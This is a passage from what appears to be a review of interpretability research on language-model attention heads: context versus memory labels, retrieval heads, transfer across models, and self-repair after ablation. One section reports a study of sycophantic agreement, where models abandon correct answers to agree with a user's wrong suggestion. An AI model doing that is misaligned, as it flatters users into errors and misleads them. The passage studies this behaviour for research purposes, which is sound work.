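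They then tested whether the heads active at a given step were essential. For each token, they ran the model once to find those heads, disabled them, and ran the step again. This reduced retrieval accuracy much more than disabling a similar number of random heads or heads from the fixed list.

In another test on Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers disabled some of the active heads and counted the heads that became active only afterwards. When they disabled five or more, between 4.5 and 7 of the newly active heads came from the fixed top 20. Other heads thus took over some of the reading, but accuracy still fell from 1.0 to 0 when they disabled 20 heads.

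The comparison favours the step-by-step method. That method selects heads that are attending to the token the model is about to produce, while the fixed list is chosen without that information. It also disables every active head at the busiest steps, where the fixed list disables only the average number. Accuracy requires an exact match, so one wrong token makes an answer count as a failure.

These results mostly concern *when* a head retrieves. The model has no memorised answer that competes with the needle, so an inactive head has not switched to favouring memory. The context label can still fit if the head retrieves from the prompt whenever it is active, although a fixed list of such heads will be incomplete at any particular step.

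*PeekKV* (Go and Park, 2026) reports that much of the variation occurs at specific points. The paper ranked heads by how strongly each attended to a single position in the prompt. The ranking at the last prompt token correlated at 0.58 with the ranking over the whole answer, compared with 0.77 at the first generated token. In programming tasks, answers began with about five formatting tokens, such as keywords. The correlation there was only 0.41 at the first generated token but rose to 0.77 at the first content token, and the most active heads stayed fairly stable across later content tokens.

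Conflict studies usually label heads by scoring them at the last prompt token, where the model predicts the start of its answer. That position is a poor guide to which heads will be active later in a long answer. Go and Park measured attention rather than head outputs, so their results don't show whether any head switched from favouring one answer to favouring the other.

### Rewording the question

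Small changes in wording cause the largest changes in behaviour. *Memory vs. Context?* tests 31 models on the same false statements about capitals, using five phrasings of the question. One prompt ends with "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" and another ends with "Of course, the capital of Poland is".

Qwen3-14B gave the memory answer 0% of the time with the first phrasing and 95% of the time with the second. This 95-point difference is the largest in the body of the paper, although the abstract gives the maximum as 80 points. Qwen3-32B went from 2.1% to 95.2%. The older GPT-2 models varied much less, by 7 to 16 points between their most and least favourable phrasings.

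The researchers measured the answers, not the heads, and a model's answer can change without any head switching between context and memory. Suppose a model's context heads add 3 logits to London and its memory heads add 2 to Warsaw. If "Of course" makes the context heads attend less to "London" and reduces their contribution to 1, the answer changes to Warsaw, even though the context heads still add to London and the memory heads still add to Warsaw.

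The result is a more direct problem for the methods that assign the labels. Jin and colleagues computed their memory scores on prompts where the model chose the memory answer. For Qwen3-14B, there would be almost no such prompts with the standard question, and very few prompts for the context scores with "Of course". Rewording the question would supply the missing prompts, but the two sets of scores would then come from different phrasings.

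Other small edits have similar effects. Changing the planted sentence from "is London" to "is not London" reduced context answers in Pythia-12B by 42 points. Someone who scores heads on only the affirmative sentence can't tell whether a context head copies the city regardless of "not" or its output depends on what the sentence claims.

### One fact in different tasks

The task can also affect which parts of a model matter for recalling a fact. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) asked models for the same facts in several ways, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false judgements. None of the prompts contained a knowledge conflict.

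For each combination of fact and task, the researchers searched for a small set of attention heads and feed-forward neurons (the individual units inside a feed-forward block). The search rewarded sets whose removal made the model fail at that fact in that task, and penalised any effect on other facts or tasks. Inserting a set's original outputs into a prompt that no longer named the subject also had to restore the answer.

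Such sets existed in all four models tested. For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing them reduced accuracy on the intended fact and task by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other tasks, or on other facts in the same task, changed by at most 8%. A model therefore uses some parts to answer "What is the capital of France?" that it doesn't need when picking Paris from a list.

Evidence from training supports the same conclusion. In 47.9% of the cases that Elhelo and colleagues could test, OLMo-3-7B learned a fact for one task but did not soon become able to use it in another task that it could already do. If all tasks drew on one shared store of facts, the fact should soon have been usable in both.

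This evidence is weaker for attention heads than for neurons. The heads selected for the same fact in different tasks had an average overlap of 0.006, but randomly chosen heads also had an overlap near zero. In Gemma-2-9B the search selected no heads, so the results for that model come only from neurons. The penalty on side effects also steers the search away from components that several tasks share, so low overlap does not rule out a shared memory head.

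Kahardipraja and colleagues found that removing the parametric heads they had identified reduced recall on two different sets of questions, which is evidence that such sharing may exist. But both sets were open questions. Testing the same heads on multiple-choice questions and true-or-false statements about the same facts would show whether their role extends across tasks.

### Labels that specify the prompt

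One response is to include the conditions in the label. Head 9.3 would then be labelled as favouring memory after a single false sentence about a capital and context after a coherent passage. This label is accurate and would be useful to someone whose system always presents information in the same format. It would be much less useful for defending against malicious passages, because an attacker can choose the wording.

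Another option is to keep only the heads that behave consistently. To select heads for their intervention, Li and colleagues discard any head that has the wrong effect on even one of their three kinds of prompt, then take the top five or ten. Enough heads remain for the method to work, so some are consistent across at least these prompts. But the selection uses only four examples, all about world capitals, which is limited evidence for a general label.

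A head's activity may also be predictable even when it varies. Lin and colleagues trained a small neural network to identify the active retrieval heads from the model's final hidden state at the same step. In Llama 3.1 8B, the network found 84% of the active heads, and 83% of the heads it picked out were active. A label such as "retrieves when the model is in this kind of state" might therefore work, although the network doesn't describe those states in a form a person could read.

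The most useful labels may describe how a head responds to its input rather than which source it favours. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, for example, lowers the score of a word that the model is about to repeat, whether the prompt's claim is true or false. The label "copy suppressor" fits the head in both cases, whereas someone using only the context and memory labels would conclude that it changes roles.

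Nobody has given head 9.3 in Gemma a comparable description. Researchers could look for one by changing the substitution prompt into the coherent prompt one feature at a time, first repeating "Beijing", then lengthening the prompt, then adding the supporting claims. Measuring the head's direct effect on both answers at each stage would show which change causes the reversal, if the direct effect reverses at all.

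## Do the labels carry over from one model to another?

A head's number identifies it only within its own model. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping two heads in a layer, along with all their matrices, would change their numbers but not the model's predictions. The procedure for finding specialised heads can carry over to another model, and so can the finding that a small set of heads largely determines which answer the model gives.

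The exception is a model made by training an existing one further. It starts with the existing model's weights, so researchers can compare the two head by head.

### The same search in a newer model

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiments of Ortu and colleagues on GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, then extended them to Llama 3.1 8B. They found a flaw in the original data. Each model was supposed to complete every fact correctly without the false sentence, but Pythia-6.9B did so for 9,137 of its 10,000 prompts and GPT-2 small for only 5,179 of its 10,000. On nearly half of the GPT-2 small prompts, the true answer was therefore not the model's memory answer, so a head that favoured the true answer was not favouring memory.

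The researchers pooled the prompts and filtered them again for each model. This left 6,098 prompts for GPT-2 small and more than 10,000 for each of the two larger models. The main findings held in the two older models. A few heads again had most of the influence, and those that favoured the true answer did so by lowering the score of the false one.

Llama 3.1 has about as many parameters as Pythia-6.9B, but its heads were much less specialised. Only head 27.20 (L27H20 in the paper) strongly favoured the false answer, while many heads shared the support for the true one. The researchers tried switching off head 27.20. They also tried multiplying by 5 the attention of heads 28.15 and 31.14, the two that most favoured the true answer. Both interventions had only a mild effect, raising true answers from 15% to 22%. They also tested a multiplier of 50, but show the result only in a chart. In GPT-2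 small, multiplying the attention of two heads by 5 raised true answers from 5% to 46%.

This is good evidence that the heads they chose do not determine the outcome of the conflict in Llama 3.1, but weaker evidence that the model has no specialised heads. Two heads are 1.4% of the heads in GPT-2 small but only 0.2% of those in Llama 3.1. Li and colleagues' pruning worked well on capitals in the closely related Llama 3 8B, so a group of heads can have a large effect even if one or two do not.

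The search may also have missed the most important heads. It ranks heads by their direct effect, and about half of each answer's final logit in Llama 3.1 appeared only in the last layer. A head that works mainly by influencing that layer would rank low. Dotsinski and colleagues leave open whether the model spreads the work over more heads or their method fails to find the specialised ones.

### Differences that come from the prompts

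Prompts can also make two models look more different than they are. Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the opening word "Redefine" with other words. Separately, they turned the unfinished sentence into a question: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. What company developed iPhone? Answer:". The table gives results for GPT-2 small before and after they amplified heads 10.7 and 11.10, counting only the true and planted answers.

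| Prompt | True answers, unmodified model | True answers, heads amplified |
|---|---|---|
| "Redefine" | 5.0% | 46.2% |
| "Assess" | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| "Validate" | 6.3% | 50.2% |
| "Verify" | 4.3% | 42.7% |
| "Fact Check" | 3.4% | 32.1% |
| "Review" | 1.9% | 30.8% |
| "Redefine", then a question | 49.8% | 94.0% |

Prompting with a question increased true answers about as much as amplifying the heads did, although the question prompts cover a somewhat different set of facts. The 94.0% figure is misleading because it excludes the 1,403 of 4,329 question prompts on which the altered model gave some other answer. With those included, 64% of the answers are true. Amplification removed 1,996 false answers but added only 593 true ones, as one would expect if the heads suppress copying and do not recall facts.

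When the researchers tested all three models with questions, the same heads competed in much the same way. But in Pythia-6.9B the true answer had a higher average logit than the false one, the reverse of the original result. Comparing one model tested on questions with another tested on repeated sentences would therefore confuse the effect of the prompt with a difference between the models.

The effect of amplification also depends on the prompt's topic. Dotsinski and colleagues sorted the original GPT-2 prompts into 26 topics and found that more than half of the prompts were about cars or computers. After amplification, the true answer was more common than the false one only for cars, computers, and internet and telecoms. On a second dataset, MQuAKE, amplification had little effect for most topics, but only 228 prompts remained after filtering.

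The researchers conclude that which heads specialise depends on the topic. I think this is stronger than their evidence supports, since the most influential heads differed only slightly between topics. Names such as "Honda Aviator" contain the true answer, and Campregher and colleagues found that amplification helps GPT-2 small much more when the prompt includes such a hint. The two heads could be suppressing copies on every topic, which would help the true answer mainly when the prompt contains it.

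### Inheritance within a model family

Retrieval heads give more consistent results. An early study, *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), looked for them in models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families. In every model, about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, meaning that they copied more than a tenth of the tokens in the hidden sentence on average. Masking the top 50 heads lowered every tested model's score on the needle test to below 50, while masking random heads lowered scores much less.

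Wu and colleagues then compared head scores between models. The correlation was above 0.8 between a base model and versions that developers had trained further for chat or longer prompts, so further training mostly kept the same retrieval heads. Between families, the correlation was below 0.1. This is little evidence about whether families have the same *types* of head, because the comparison matches heads by position. If two models had equally specialised retrieval heads at unrelated positions, the correlation would still be near zero. The similar share of retrieval heads across families is better evidence that they have something in common, although it depends on the threshold for counting a head as a retrieval head.

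*DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends both findings, using retrieval heads in Llama 3.1 8B and three Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. Earlier researchers had identified these heads with questions from Natural Questions, by measuring how much attention each head pays to the relevant part of a text. *DYSCO* applied the same heads to other tasks, including following a path through a long list of links. As the list grew, Qwen3-8B's accuracy at each step fell from over 90% to about 20%, but its retrieval heads still ranked the correct link among the top 5% at most steps.

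Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, tested whether head scores carry over from language models to versions adapted to process images. For each head, they trained a linear classifier to tell correct answers from false ones, given a passage or image, and used its accuracy as the head's score. Scores in the original models and their adapted versions correlated at about 0.77 to 0.98. When the researchers used different datasets for the two models, the correlations in the Vicuna family fell to between 0.51 and 0.64. Between Vicuna and the unrelated Mistral 7B, the correlations were only 0.04 to 0.08.

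The labels probably carry over from Vicuna to its descendants because the additional training barely changed the heads' weights. The average difference between Vicuna and its descendants was about 0.03, compared with 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral. However, a high score does not prove that a head is a context head. The passages in one of the main datasets state real facts, so a head could also use stored knowledge to tell correct answers from false ones.

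Choi and colleagues also tried to align Vicuna with Mistral by rotating the classifiers' weights, which raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.31. They take this as evidence that the two families share some structure. But they fitted the rotation using Mistral's own classifiers, so some of the increase may come from the fitting. They also still matched heads by number, so the test could not pair a head with one that does the same job at a different position in the other model.

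### What post-training changes

Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, can strengthen some heads more than others. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly until the user suggests a wrong answer, as in "I believe the answer is (B)". This setup resembles a knowledge conflict, with the user's opinion in place of the false sentence.

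In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, heads in earlier layers brought the user's opinion to the last token, and heads from layer 17 onwards retrieved an answer. The later heads carried the correct answer when the user gave no opinion and the user's answer when the user gave one, so neither a context label nor a memory label would fit them well.

Chen and colleagues compared this model with its base version by replacing each head's output with its output on a related prompt. A score of 1 means the replacement fully restored the model's original answer.

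| | Opinion heads | Answer-retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|
| Shared between the two top tens | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation of effects | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Average effect, base model | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| Average effect, tuned model | 0.116 | 0.118 |

The averages are for the ten heads with the strongest effects in the tuned model. Post-training left answer retrieval almost unchanged but seems to have more than doubled the effect of the opinion heads. The doubling probably overstates the general change, because choosing the strongest heads in the tuned model favours those whose effects grew the most. Across all the early heads, the regression slope was 1.33, which suggests an increase of about a third. The two models also received differently formatted prompts, since the base model has no chat format. Even so, scores from a base model may identify most of the right heads in its assistant version while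 underestimating their effects.

Other kinds of post-training can change more. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) found that different training methods made different heads important in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model. Reinforcement learning added far fewer important heads than training on worked solutions did. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) found that post-training changed which heads the model uses to infer a task from instructions, but appeared not to change which it uses to infer a task from examples. Neither study tested knowledge conflicts, but both suggest that whether heads keep their roles after post-training depends on the task and the kind of training.

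### The same job in different heads

A model's heads can change much more during its initial training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked these changes in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These models are now old and small, but their developers saved 154 versions of each during training, which made the study possible.

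The researchers looked for circuits, small sets of connected components that reproduce most of a model's performance on a task. One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In Pythia-160m, head 4.6 began copying the correct name after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped after about 30 billion. On another task, head 5.9 lost its role late in training as head 11.0 took on more of the same work.

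The overall method of solving the name task stayed stable while individual heads changed. Researchers measured how much each step in the circuit contributed to performance, and these contributions did not change dramatically once the circuit had formed. Larger models used similar steps but generally needed more components. A description of the steps therefore carried over better than a list of heads, at least on simple tasks and in one family of models.

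Whether a label carries over can depend on its wording, as copy suppression heads show. In the original study of the name task, in GPT-2 small, these heads lowered the score of the correct name. In the Pythia models, they helped by lowering the score of the wrong name, which appears twice in the sentence. If we labelled heads by which answer they make more likely, the same type of head would get opposite labels in the two families, whereas "copy suppression" describes it in both.

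### How concentrated the work is

The number of heads that matter also varies between models. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) studied conflicts between facts within a model's memory and measured how the effect of an intervention grew with the number of heads. Most of the gain came from the top 2% of heads in Qwen3-4B (about 23 heads) and OPT-2.7B (about 20), but from the top 5% in GPT-2 XL (about 60) and Llama 3.2 1B (about 26). A number or percentage of heads that works in one model may therefore be too high or too low in another.

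How much a function is concentrated in a few heads also depends on the task. Chen and colleagues found that four heads carried most of the user's opinion in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. They tested questions on which the model had agreed with the user's error, and replacing those heads' outputs with the ones produced when the opinion was absent reduced agreement from 100% to 13.5%. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the opinion was spread across more heads. However, Dotsinski and colleagues found the least specialisation in Llama 3.1, so its heads can't be called specialised or unspecialised in general.

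### Which models researchers have tested

Studies of context and memory heads cover the GPT-2, GPT-J, OPT, Pythia, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The largest model studied is LLaMA2-13B, from 2023, and the newer ones have at most 9 billion parameters. Research on retrieval heads includes larger models, such as Yi-34B, Mixtral 8×7B and Qwen3-32B, but it tests whether heads find information in the prompt, not whether they favour it over memory.

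None of these studies tests a closed frontier model. The methods require access to a model's internal activations, which companies do not normally give to outside researchers. The 31 open models in *Memory vs. Context?* respond very differently to the same conflicts, so it is risky to assume that a much larger model has the same kinds of context and memory heads.

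## Do other components compensate when a head is removed?

One requirement for a clean label was that removing a head should cost the model what the head contributed. Often it costs less. Suppose a context head adds 2.0 to the logit for "Rome", but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.5. Changes elsewhere in the network must have made up the other 1.5. This is self-repair, which Rushing and Nanda define as the difference between two changes:

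$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

$\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the answer's final logit, and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. In the example, self-repair is −0.5 − (−2.0) = 1.5. The second term is −2.0 only if the replacement output adds nothing directly to the "Rome" logit. If it adds 0.3, the head's direct effect falls by 1.7, and self-repair is 1.2.

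The result is negative when the logit falls by more than the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, because later components work worse without the head's output. The word "repair" describes only the outcome. Ablating the head changes the residual stream that later components read, and the resulting changes in their outputs happen to offset part of the fall in the logit.

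### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues described the first well-documented case of compensation in 2022, in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete a sentence about Mary and John with the right name, "Mary". Three heads, called name movers, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. When Wang and colleagues ablated these heads, eight others, called backup name movers, contributed more to the right name than before.

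In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how other components compensate by replacing the outputs of the three name movers with zeros and tracking the difference between the right name's logit and the wrong one's. The table shows the direct contributions to that difference.

| Source | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 |
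| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Final lead, including other components | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The three heads directly contributed 2.52 to the lead, but removing them reduced it by only 0.28. By Rushing and Nanda's definition, changes elsewhere in the model offset 89% of the heads' direct contribution.

The backup heads account for only about half of this. Their contribution rose by 1.11, while that of the 133 other heads rose by 1.17. Together, those other heads had been reducing support for the right name. They include the copy suppressors, heads 10.7 and 11.10, which should lower "Mary" less when the model predicts it less strongly. Much of the apparent replacement may therefore be reduced suppression, although Gong and colleagues do not report how the 1.17 divides among the 133 heads.

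The label "backup" also depends on the task. Rushing and Nanda observed the same heads moving names in more general text. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, those heads began moving names on this task too, so both kinds of head seem to respond to the same cue.

Rushing and Nanda speculate that several heads can do the same job, and that the first one to receive the cue does it and removes the cue for the rest. Ablating that head leaves the cue for a later one. They note that some other kinds of head don't seem to undergo self-repair. If they are right, a head's contribution on a prompt depends partly on what earlier heads have done. A head that can copy "Rome" could then score near zero because another head copied it first.

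### Ablating whole layers

The evidence for backup heads comes from one small model and one kind of sentence. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for compensation in factual recall. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts from COUNTERFACT, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated a whole attention layer or feed-forward block at a time, so their results do not show what happens when a single head is removed.

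For each ablation, the researchers replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured the logit of the model's top answer. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than the layer's direct effect. The researchers had expected it to fall by at least that much, since an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

In the examples studied, ablating one attention layer made a single later attention layer contribute more, while the others stayed almost the same. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. Together, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where compensation was strongest. The balance between them shifted with depth, and by layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the response came from feed-forward blocks.

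Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so it can arise without that technique. Dropout could still have strengthened the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

The prompts contained no false claims and did not state the answer, so the model had to recall it. Compensation can therefore affect recall, the memory side of a conflict, as well as copying from the context. The study doesn't show whether the later attention layer recalled the fact again or used something that earlier layers had already retrieved.

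### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of each head in Pythia-1B, one at a time, with that head's output on unrelated text, and measured the logit of the correct next token over a million tokens of the model's training data. They ran similar tests on models of other sizes and families. Since a head usually matters for only a small share of tokens, they looked separately at the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect.

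Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, so it is not limited to artificial sentences or to the removal of entire layers. On average, removing a head still lowered the correct token's logit, but by less than the head's direct effect, so the repair was only partial.

The amount of repair also varied widely between tokens. For the same head, later components might offset almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another, where the model did better without the head. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of that effect was not clearly related to the drop in the logit when the head was ablated. No fixed correction, such as assuming that later components restore 70% of every loss, would therefore recover a head's contribution from the effect of ablating it.

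Rushing and Nanda think that most searches for important heads can tolerate self-repair. A few heads matter far more than the rest, so they should still rank near the top even if ablation understates their effects. Studies that label a fixed share of heads, such as the top 5%, are less reliable near the cut-off, where differences in self-repair could decide which heads are included.

### Repair by rescaling

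Part of the compensation involves no other head or neuron. Just before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$, which enlarges everything that remains. If nothing else in the network responds, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

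Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale therefore offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

The ablation method affects how often this happens. For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in the same model, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even where the head had supported that token.

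Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They treat the figure as a rough indication. (Elsewhere in the paper they describe it as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.)

Rescaling should matter less when a study compares two answers, because it multiplies both logits by the same factor. If the logit for Rome is 1.0 higher than the logit for Paris, multiplying both by 1.02 widens the gap by only 0.02. Results from the name task support this. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation at its original scale, the backup heads kept about 80% of the increase in their influence.

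### Neurons that stop erasing

Feed-forward neurons can also compensate by no longer cancelling part of the head's effect, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a token's logit, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0, and self-repair is 0.7.

A few neurons can account for much of the compensation. For one head in a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, the most important of the 11,008 neurons in the final feed-forward block compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases studied. The neurons responsible vary with the prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to repair on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly in both directions, and their changes largely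 cancelled out.

In this example, the neuron doesn't replace the removed head, since it never raises the correct token's logit. It lowers that logit by less when the head is removed, because there is less to subtract from. Backup heads seem different because they raise the correct name's logit, and raise it more once the name mover heads are removed. Two papers from 2026 disagree about how different the two cases are.

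### Heads that matter only after others are gone

Removing a backup head from an intact model changes little, so the head is easy to overlook. Gong and colleagues showed how misleading such one-at-a-time tests can be. The table shows how much the right name's lead drops from 2.57, its value before any heads are removed.

| Heads removed | Sum of separate effects | Effect of removing them together |
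|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all 11 heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate tests predict. About half of the right name's lead still remains, so the model has other ways to favour that name.

To find backups, Gong and colleagues start with a known set of heads $\mathcal{S}$ and measure every other head $u$ twice, once with the set present and once with the set removed:

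$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed, } \mathcal{S} \text{ already gone}) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed, } \mathcal{S} \text{ present})$$

$\mathcal{E}$ measures how much the scores for all possible next tokens change, with more weight on likely tokens. Its value is zero for a head that matters equally in both conditions, however important that head is, and positive for a backup.

The researchers judged the ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup, which is 0.5 by chance. Growth scored 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best of the standard importance scores computed on the intact model. When they instead removed sets of three other heads, chosen because removing them did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40. The score depends on *which* heads are removed, not just on how much the removal damages the model.

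Despite the AUC of 0.941, only four of the eight known backups were among the eight top-ranked heads. Two simple measurements on the intact model also did about as well as growth. How closely the size of a head's output tracks the outputs of the name movers scored 0.93, and how strongly a head attends to the right name scored 0.96. Backup heads look irrelevant when researchers measure how much each head matters, but even in the intact model their attention and activity resemble those of the name movers.

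Backup heads are known only for this one task in GPT-2 small. For a broader test, Gong and colleagues removed other sets of heads and measured how much each remaining head compensated. They held that head at its original output, so that it could not respond to the removal, and recorded the further loss. The correlation between growth and this measure was positive in 11 of 12 tests but averaged only 0.12. So far, growth only weakly predicts which heads compensate outside the original example.

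### Compensation as a standing response

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that a later component responds to an earlier one all the time, and that an ablation only changes what it responds to. They therefore dispute the idea that some components are held in reserve until others are removed.

They studied four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge short statements true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the asserted fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. The researchers moved the activation of these core neurons in steps from its value on one statement to its value on the partner. If $a$ is the first value and $a'$ the second, the core's activation at dose $\lambda$ is

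$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a - a'}{2}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the core as it was, 0 puts it halfway, and −1 swaps in the partner's value. At each dose, the researchers measured how much a later component $r$ contributed to the correct verdict. Between +1 and −1, they say, the contribution follows a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

For one neuron in Gemma 2 9B, on true statements, $\text{own}_r$ is −0.33 and $\gamma_r$ is −0.73. The neuron contributes −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 at the halfway point and +0.40 after a full swap. On Ahmad and colleagues' account, the neuron responded to the core in the same way throughout, although a researcher who measured only the first and last values would see it switch from opposing the correct verdict to supporting it.

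Of 81 later components, 68 made contributions that varied reliably with the strength of the core's signal. The contributions of 52 rose as the signal weakened, and the researchers call these components counterweights. The contributions of the other 16, called relays, fell as the signal weakened. Most of the 68 were feed-forward neurons, and none was a whole attention head. The researchers tested only components whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so 68 out of 81 is not an estimate for the whole network.

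The word "law" somewhat overstates the result. Lines fitted to the responses at three doses predicted the responses at two other doses reasonably well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model. But a quadratic curve predicted them better, and the response levelled off beyond a dose of −1. These results are good evidence that the response is smooth and roughly proportional, but weaker evidence that it is strictly linear.

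Ahmad and colleagues tested whole heads on the name task in GPT-2 small. They varied the strength of two of the three name movers and measured the response of ten heads in later layers. Seven responded linearly, and all seven acted as counterweights to the change. One of them was the third name mover, so a name mover can compensate for other name movers. Head 10.7, the copy suppressor, had a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next steepest. This agrees with the calculation above, in which heads that had opposed the right name supplied much of the repair.

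Their framework also shows why different ablation methods can give different estimates of compensation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. A researcher might describe setting it to either 2 or 0 as "removing" the neuron. Setting it to 2 gives a dose of 0, which removes the difference between the two statements. Setting it to 0 gives a dose of −2, past the value for the false partner. The intact model is at a dose of +1, so the first intervention changes the dose by 1 and the second by 3. A counterweight would respond three times as much to the second if its response stayed linear that far.

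### Where the two accounts conflict

Both papers find that some heads contribute more once the name movers are weaker. Any head whose contribution rises steadily in this way has a negative slope by definition, so the finding that compensating heads are counterweights is not evidence against backups. A head with a negative slope also need not oppose the right answer in the intact model. The backup heads as a group directly support the right name there, with a contribution of 0.57, so "standing opposition" describes head 10.7 better than it describes the backups.

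The two accounts of backup heads differ in what they predict for small disturbances. If a backup is switched off until the name movers fail, weakening them by 5% should leave it unchanged. If it is always responding, its output should rise by about a twentieth of the full increase. McGrath and colleagues had already described both possibilities as toy models in 2023. In one, a later component always subtracts what an earlier one wrote. In the other, it does nothing until the earlier output is wrong, and then supplies the correct value.

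Gong and colleagues define a dormant backup with a mathematical example that does not fit the second toy model. In their example, the main heads supply a fraction $q$ of the needed signal and the backup supplies the remaining $1 - q$. The backup contributes nothing when $q$ is 1, but 0.05 when $q$ is 0.95. Gong and colleagues would call this head dormant and Ahmad and colleagues would call it a counterweight with a constant slope, so the two papers differ here only in terminology.

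Gong and colleagues also have data supporting the standing response. They reduced the name movers' output in four equal steps and measured the average further loss from removing a backup head at each step.

| Name-mover output remaining | Loss from removing one backup head |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.047 |
| 75% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 25% | 0.090 |
| 0% | 0.104 |

The increases are almost equal, with no sign of a threshold. But an average over eight heads could look linear even if each head switched on at a different point, and steps of 25% could miss a threshold close to the intact state.

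Head 10.6 would be worth testing individually. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant backup, because its direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name movers are removed. Ahmad and colleagues found no slope for it that was reliably different from zero in their main analysis. The experiments differ in how many heads they changed (three or two), what values they substituted (zeros or values from a partner prompt), and whether they measured only direct effects or included later changes.

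Researchers could distinguish the accounts by weakening all three name movers in steps of a few per cent and measuring head 10.6 in the same way at every step. A flat response followed by a sudden rise would support a dormant backup, while a steady rise from the first step would support a standing response. Ahmad and colleagues accept that it would count against their explanation if a component had almost no response in the intact model and became active only under ablation.

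### Why a score and a pruning effect can differ

Compensation occurs and matters for the labels, whichever account of it is right. Jin and colleagues use path patching, which holds the other heads fixed and so stops them from compensating, and pruning, which lets the rest of the network run freely and so allows compensation.

The 1.5 of self-repair in the opening example could come from two invented heads, B and C:

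| Head | Push on Rome, intact model | Push on Rome, A removed |
|---|---|---|
| A, copies Rome | +2.0 | 0 |
| B, backup for A | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| C, suppresses copies | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Total | +1.3 | +0.8 |

Removing A lowers the logit for Rome by 2.0 if B and C are held fixed, but by only 0.5 if both can change. A's score is therefore four times the effect of pruning it. Head B scores only 0.1 and would probably not appear on a list of context heads. If C stays at −0.4, pruning A and B together lowers the logit by 1.7, nearly three times the sum of their separate pruning effects.

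The fixed-head score of 2.0 is better evidence of what A writes, while the drop of 0.5 is better evidence of what pruning A will achieve. The context label can therefore still be right when the drop is small, and a head with a high score may not control the answer. Rushing and Nanda suggest path patching as one way to limit the unexpected effects of ablation, and this makes sense when the aim is to describe the head.

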